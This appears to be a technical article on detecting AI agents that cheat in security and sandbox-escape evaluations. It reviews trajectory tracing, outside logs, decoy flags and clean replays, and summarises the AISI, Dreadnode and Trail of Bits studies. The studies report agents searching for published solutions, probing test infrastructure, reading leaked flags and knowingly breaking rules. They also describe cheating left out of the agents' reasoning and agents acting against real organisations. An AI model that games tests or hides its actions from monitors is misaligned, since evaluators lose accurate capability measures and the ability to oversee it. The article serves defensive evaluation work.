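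An easier check is to find where the flag first appears in the trajectory and look at the command that produced it. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) does this for submitted answers in general, tracing each value to the output of a command, material the agent received, or text the agent typed. If a flag first appears in the results of a search through a disk image, the agent used a leak. If it appears nowhere before the agent submits it, the agent guessed it, remembered it or worked it out.

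This check can miss a value that the agent passes through a program. An agent could write an "exploit" that reads the flag from a leaked file and prints it. The flag would then look like the output of an attack, so someone still has to read the program.

Some shortcuts leave no record of how the agent got the information it used. In one CVE-Bench run, Claude Opus 4.6 used an application's secret key without looking it up, apparently because it remembered the key from training. Both scanners detected this, but neither they nor the human reviewer could determine whether it broke the rules.

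### The UK AI Security Institute's study

AISI used a language-model monitor to look for attempted cheating in its cyber tests, and published the results in July 2026. The monitor read each agent's reasoning and actions and labelled both the whole run and individual steps. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the sample as 475 runs for each of five models. The rates, as The Decoder lists them, were:

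| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs, the sampling error is about three percentage points either way, so the gap between the top and bottom of the table is probably real, but the order of the three GPT models could be due to chance.

AISI calls these rates lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. AISI estimated how many by testing the monitor on cheating that people had found by hand. The monitor may have missed more than this test suggests, since cheats that people find by hand are likely to be the easier ones to notice. It may also miss more cheating by some models than by others, which would distort comparisons between them.

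The tests were general security challenges, such as reverse-engineering a compiled program or exploiting a vulnerability in a simulated network. The common shortcuts were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the test's scope and probing the evaluation software. The rates include failed attempts, so they don't measure how often an agent would get a flag through a leak in a kernel or browser test.

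The AISI study also gives good reasons not to rely on an agent's own account. Models confessed inconsistently, as described earlier, and often left their cheating out of their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, according to The Decoder, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the prohibited action in 40% of cases. AISI could not check GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 because it did not have full access to their reasoning. In some runs, a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway.

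An agent's denial that it used a shortcut is very weak evidence, but an admission is still useful because it shows a reviewer where to look, and the reviewer can check it against the commands.

### Logs kept outside the agent's reach

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording file access and tool use from outside the agent's environment. In an exploitation test, the host can record every connection to the QEMU monitor, a debugger port or Docker's socket. The target can log each kernel module that loads and each process that opens the flag's disk, and immediately send those records to another machine.

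Such logs don't depend on anything the agent writes. They can also show what a compiled program did, when the trajectory shows only the command that started it.

Once an agent controls the target's kernel, only the records that have already left the machine are safe. A real exploit and a leak can both end with reading the flag's disk, so the log has to capture an earlier step, such as a login or a debugger connection, to distinguish them. Host logs normally don't record an agent's search of a supplied disk image in its own workspace.

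Somebody also has to act on the logs. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Its investigation found that agents in 10 of 122 test runs had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. But a passage from AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), says the activity began on 25 July, so it had gone on for up to three days before AISI discovered it.

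An exploitation test can use a simpler check. An agent has no legitimate reason to connect to the scored target's QEMU monitor, so the harness can stop a run at the first connection.

### Decoy flags

Abdelnabi and colleagues also suggest planting hidden random values, called canaries, where an honest agent has no reason to look. If the agent submits one, it has reached something it shouldn't have. A designer can extend this by putting a different value in every location where a flag might leak.

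Take a kernel test in which the harness generates four random values, all in the same format, before each run:

| Location | Value ends in | What submitting it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Flag disk of the scored target | 71c2 | The agent got data from the scored target |
| Supplied boot archive | a09e | The agent searched the archive |
| Flag disk of the practice copy | 3d58 | The agent read its own practice machine |
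| Old snapshot on the host | e4b7 | The agent reached the harness's saved files |

If the agent submits the value ending in e4b7, the decoy flag stored in the saved snapshots, the harness marks it wrong and the designer learns that the agent can reach the snapshots. Had the snapshot held the real flag, the harness would have wrongly recorded a kernel exploit. An empty snapshot would also have prevented that error, but the designer would not have learned that the agent could open it.

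If the agent opens the QEMU monitor and reads the flag from the guest's memory, it submits the same value ending in 71c2 as it would after a real exploit. Decoys reveal where a value was stored, so they work well against stray copies, but they can't distinguish between two ways of reading the original. A test with a flag helper can do a little better, because the helper could return a different value depending on which program called it.

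The harness should treat submitting a decoy, but not just reading one, as evidence that the agent used a shortcut. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, built text games with planted shortcuts and counted any read of a hidden solution file as cheating. That works for Wordle, but in a kernel test an honest agent may unpack the boot archive to prepare its exploit, and it will then see any decoy inside. Even submitting a decoy may be innocent if the value came from the practice copy, since an agent can confuse the two machines.

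Decoys can also interfere with the test. *AgentLSD* (2026) adds misleading material to security challenges, including decoys that draw an agent away from its goal, waste its time or convince it that it has already succeeded. A badly placed decoy could do the same by accident and make a capable agent fail.

Fixed rules can detect, without a judge, when an agent uses a planted shortcut, but they cover only the shortcuts that the designer thought to plant. How often agents take a shortcut also depends on which one is planted. Roth and colleagues tested 12 models, which read the hidden solution in zero to 56.3% of three-game sessions, depending on the model. In a separate experiment, most models cheated more as the games got harder.

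Planted shortcuts can also measure how much a reviewer misses. If a designer knows from the submitted values that 20 runs used a decoy, they can give the scanner those trajectories without the labels and count how many it flags.

### Replaying the exploit on a fresh target

AgentEscapeBench uses a clean replay, which runs the agent's finished exploit on a fresh target with a new flag. A program that prints a flag copied from an old snapshot, a practice machine or another agent will print the wrong one.

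But a leak that is part of the target's standard setup will also work in a replay. Before Marchand and colleagues closed the default-password login in SandboxEscapeBench, a script that used it would have worked on every fresh copy and returned the new flag each time.

A stricter replay also closes the other routes, for example by blocking the login service and removing the monitor. If the program then fails, it may have been using one of them. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) compares a leaky grader with a strict one in this way on coding tasks. It counts a submission as a confirmed cheat only if it passes the leaky grader, fails the strict one and contains a known cheating mechanism. It requires all three because a strict grader may reject honest work for an unrelated reason, and suspicious code may never run or may not have been needed to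 pass. As a result, the rule can't confirm unfamiliar kinds of cheating.

Replays are also awkward when there is no finished program to rerun. In SandboxEscapeBench, for example, the designer would have to ask for a script as well as the flag.

The table shows which leaks each method catches. It leaves out trajectories, which usually contain some trace of every leak listed, though a reviewer may overlook that trace.

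| Leak | Outside logs | Decoy flags | Clean replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag in a supplied image or archive | Miss it | Catch it | Catches it |
| Flag in an old snapshot on the host | Catch it if they cover file access | Catch it | Catches it |
| Flag that the agent can recompute | Miss it | Miss it | Catches it, unless the program repeats the calculation |
| QEMU monitor or debugger port | Catch it | Miss it | Misses it if the port is open on the fresh target |
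| Default login | Catch it | Miss it | Misses it if the login works on the fresh target |
| Readable flag disk | Catch it if the target reports device access | Miss it | Misses it if the permissions are the same |
| Kernel module loading | Catch it if the report leaves the target in time | Miss it | Misses it if loading is still allowed |

Logs and decoys work well together because logs are best at catching the use of an interface and decoys are best at catching stray copies. None of the three methods reliably detects a substitute vulnerability. Detecting one requires a judge or a comparison with a patched target.

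### The Dreadnode study

Kouremetis and colleagues, at the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges. Thirteen were cryptography puzzles, and the rest were web, reverse-engineering and miscellaneous tasks. Like AISI's study, theirs covers general security work and has no category for kernel or browser-engine exploitation.

Each model attempted each challenge once under each of three prompts. The first didn't mention cheating. The standard prompt told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately, without searching online for the solution or reading the flag from the test's own files. The severe prompt listed prohibited actions, told the agent that the evaluators were monitoring it and threatened automatic failure. The analysis leaves out 23 of the 1,518 resulting trajectories because one model stopped working under the standard prompt.

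The audit had four stages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every trajectory and classified the agent's actions. A program then searched for telltale patterns, such as a web query containing the competition's name. Where the two disagreed, the model reviewed the trajectory again, and a person decided the cases that were still unresolved. Kouremetis and colleagues added the later stages after finding that the model missed cheating in trajectories of more than 100 messages, and the average trajectory had about 111.

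| | No instruction | Standard prompt | Severe prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with attempted cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Solve rate (passes with no sign of cheating) | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Share of passes that involved cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| Cases of web cheating | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Cases of infrastructure probing | 15 | 29 | 20 |

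Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap between the first pass rate and solve rate to cheating, which is probably too much. A run counts as cheating after a single search for a published solution, even if the search returns nothing, and the agent might have solved the challenge anyway. With no instruction, only 8 of Claude Opus 4.8's 19 passes were clean. Under the standard prompt it had 20 clean passes, so it could evidently solve most of these challenges without help.

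If the solve rates under the other two prompts are closer to the models' real ability, cheating raised the original pass rate by about 5 to 7 points. This estimate is rough because each model had only one attempt per challenge and the audit could have missed some cheating.

On three challenges, though, the inflation is hard to dispute. With no instruction, models passed them 20 times, and every pass showed signs of cheating. Under the other two prompts, models passed them 17 times, and all but one of those passes showed such signs.

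The severe prompt also changed the kind of cheating. Web cheating fell by 84%, while infrastructure probing rose from 15 cases to 20. A rise that small could be chance, but seven models that had not probed the infrastructure without an instruction did so under the severe prompt. Kernel and browser tests often restrict internet access, so the prompt worked best on a shortcut that these tests often block already. It showed no clear effect on infrastructure probing, which is the shortcut most like a grader leak.

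Agents sometimes broke the rules knowingly. Under the severe prompt, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a published solution and wrote that it should not read it. About 80 messages later, it read the solution and used it to get the flag.

### Why earlier estimates were lower

Kouremetis and colleagues contrast their result with two earlier estimates for Cybench, the figure from CAISI's logs and one from the Meerkat study, which Stein, Brown and colleagues published in April 2026.

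| Estimate | Rate | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | At least 0.3% | Successful solutions due to cheating | All runs |
| Stein, Brown and colleagues | 3.4% (16 of 464) | Solutions found through public write-ups or by overwriting tests | Successful runs |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | 37.1% (78 of 210) | Passes with any cheating attempt | Successful runs |

The different denominators explain only part of the gap, because the 78 passes are still 15.4% of all runs, about 50 times CAISI's figure. Stein, Brown and colleagues also used a stricter definition than Dreadnode's, counting a web search only if the agent then downloaded a write-up.

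The audits were also likely to make different errors. CAISI used a language model to find candidates and had people confirm every successful case, which removes false alarms but does not find cases the model missed. Kouremetis and colleagues tuned their pattern search to miss as little as possible and relied on the later stages to remove false alarms. They did not measure the accuracy of the whole process on a separate set of labelled runs.

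They also suggest that other evaluators' default instructions may already discourage cheating. This doesn't seem to explain CAISI's low figure, because Hamin and Edelman say their prompts didn't tell models not to look up Cybench solutions. Easier access to the web is a better explanation. Dreadnode gave its agents dedicated tools for searching and reading web pages, while CAISI's agents found walkthroughs with general coding tools. Dreadnode's models were also newer, and Hamin and Edelman found only o3 and GPT-5, among the most recent models they examined, solving Cybench challenges with online answers.

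### The Trail of Bits test

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes a test from August 2026 that relied unusually heavily on detecting shortcuts afterwards. A researcher at the security company asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of a QEMU virtual machine and read a flag file. But the agent started outside the virtual machine, on the researcher's own computer, with a login to the guest, because the researcher expected escape attempts to freeze or crash the guest and interrupt any agent running inside it.

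This arrangement breaks the path condition from the start if the agent's account could read the flag file:

- agent's process on the host → flag

The researcher accepted the risk because the computer held nothing important and someone could audit any final exploit for cheating. The flag therefore proved very little, so detecting cheating depended almost entirely on the audit.

Trail of Bits reports three escapes, although the first attempt froze the host before it finished. It doesn't explain how the audit was done, but it identifies the flaws behind the later escapes, describes what each one contributed, and says it reported the unpatched ones to the affected software's developers. These details are much better evidence than the flag. The agent also kept a research log, which would help a reviewer follow its work but is still the agent's own account.

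A strong addition would be a clean replay, which runs the finished exploit inside a new virtual machine, with a new flag, on a host the agent had never accessed. This would rule out a copied flag, but it would not show that the agent could have developed the exploit from inside the guest. An agent on the host can read the exact kernel version and settings and may be able to watch the effects of each failed attempt, which an attacker in the guest normally can't do.

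Running the agent on a third machine that can access only the guest would avoid most of this. A crash of the guest or the host would no longer stop the agent, and the agent couldn't reach the flag until it escaped the guest.
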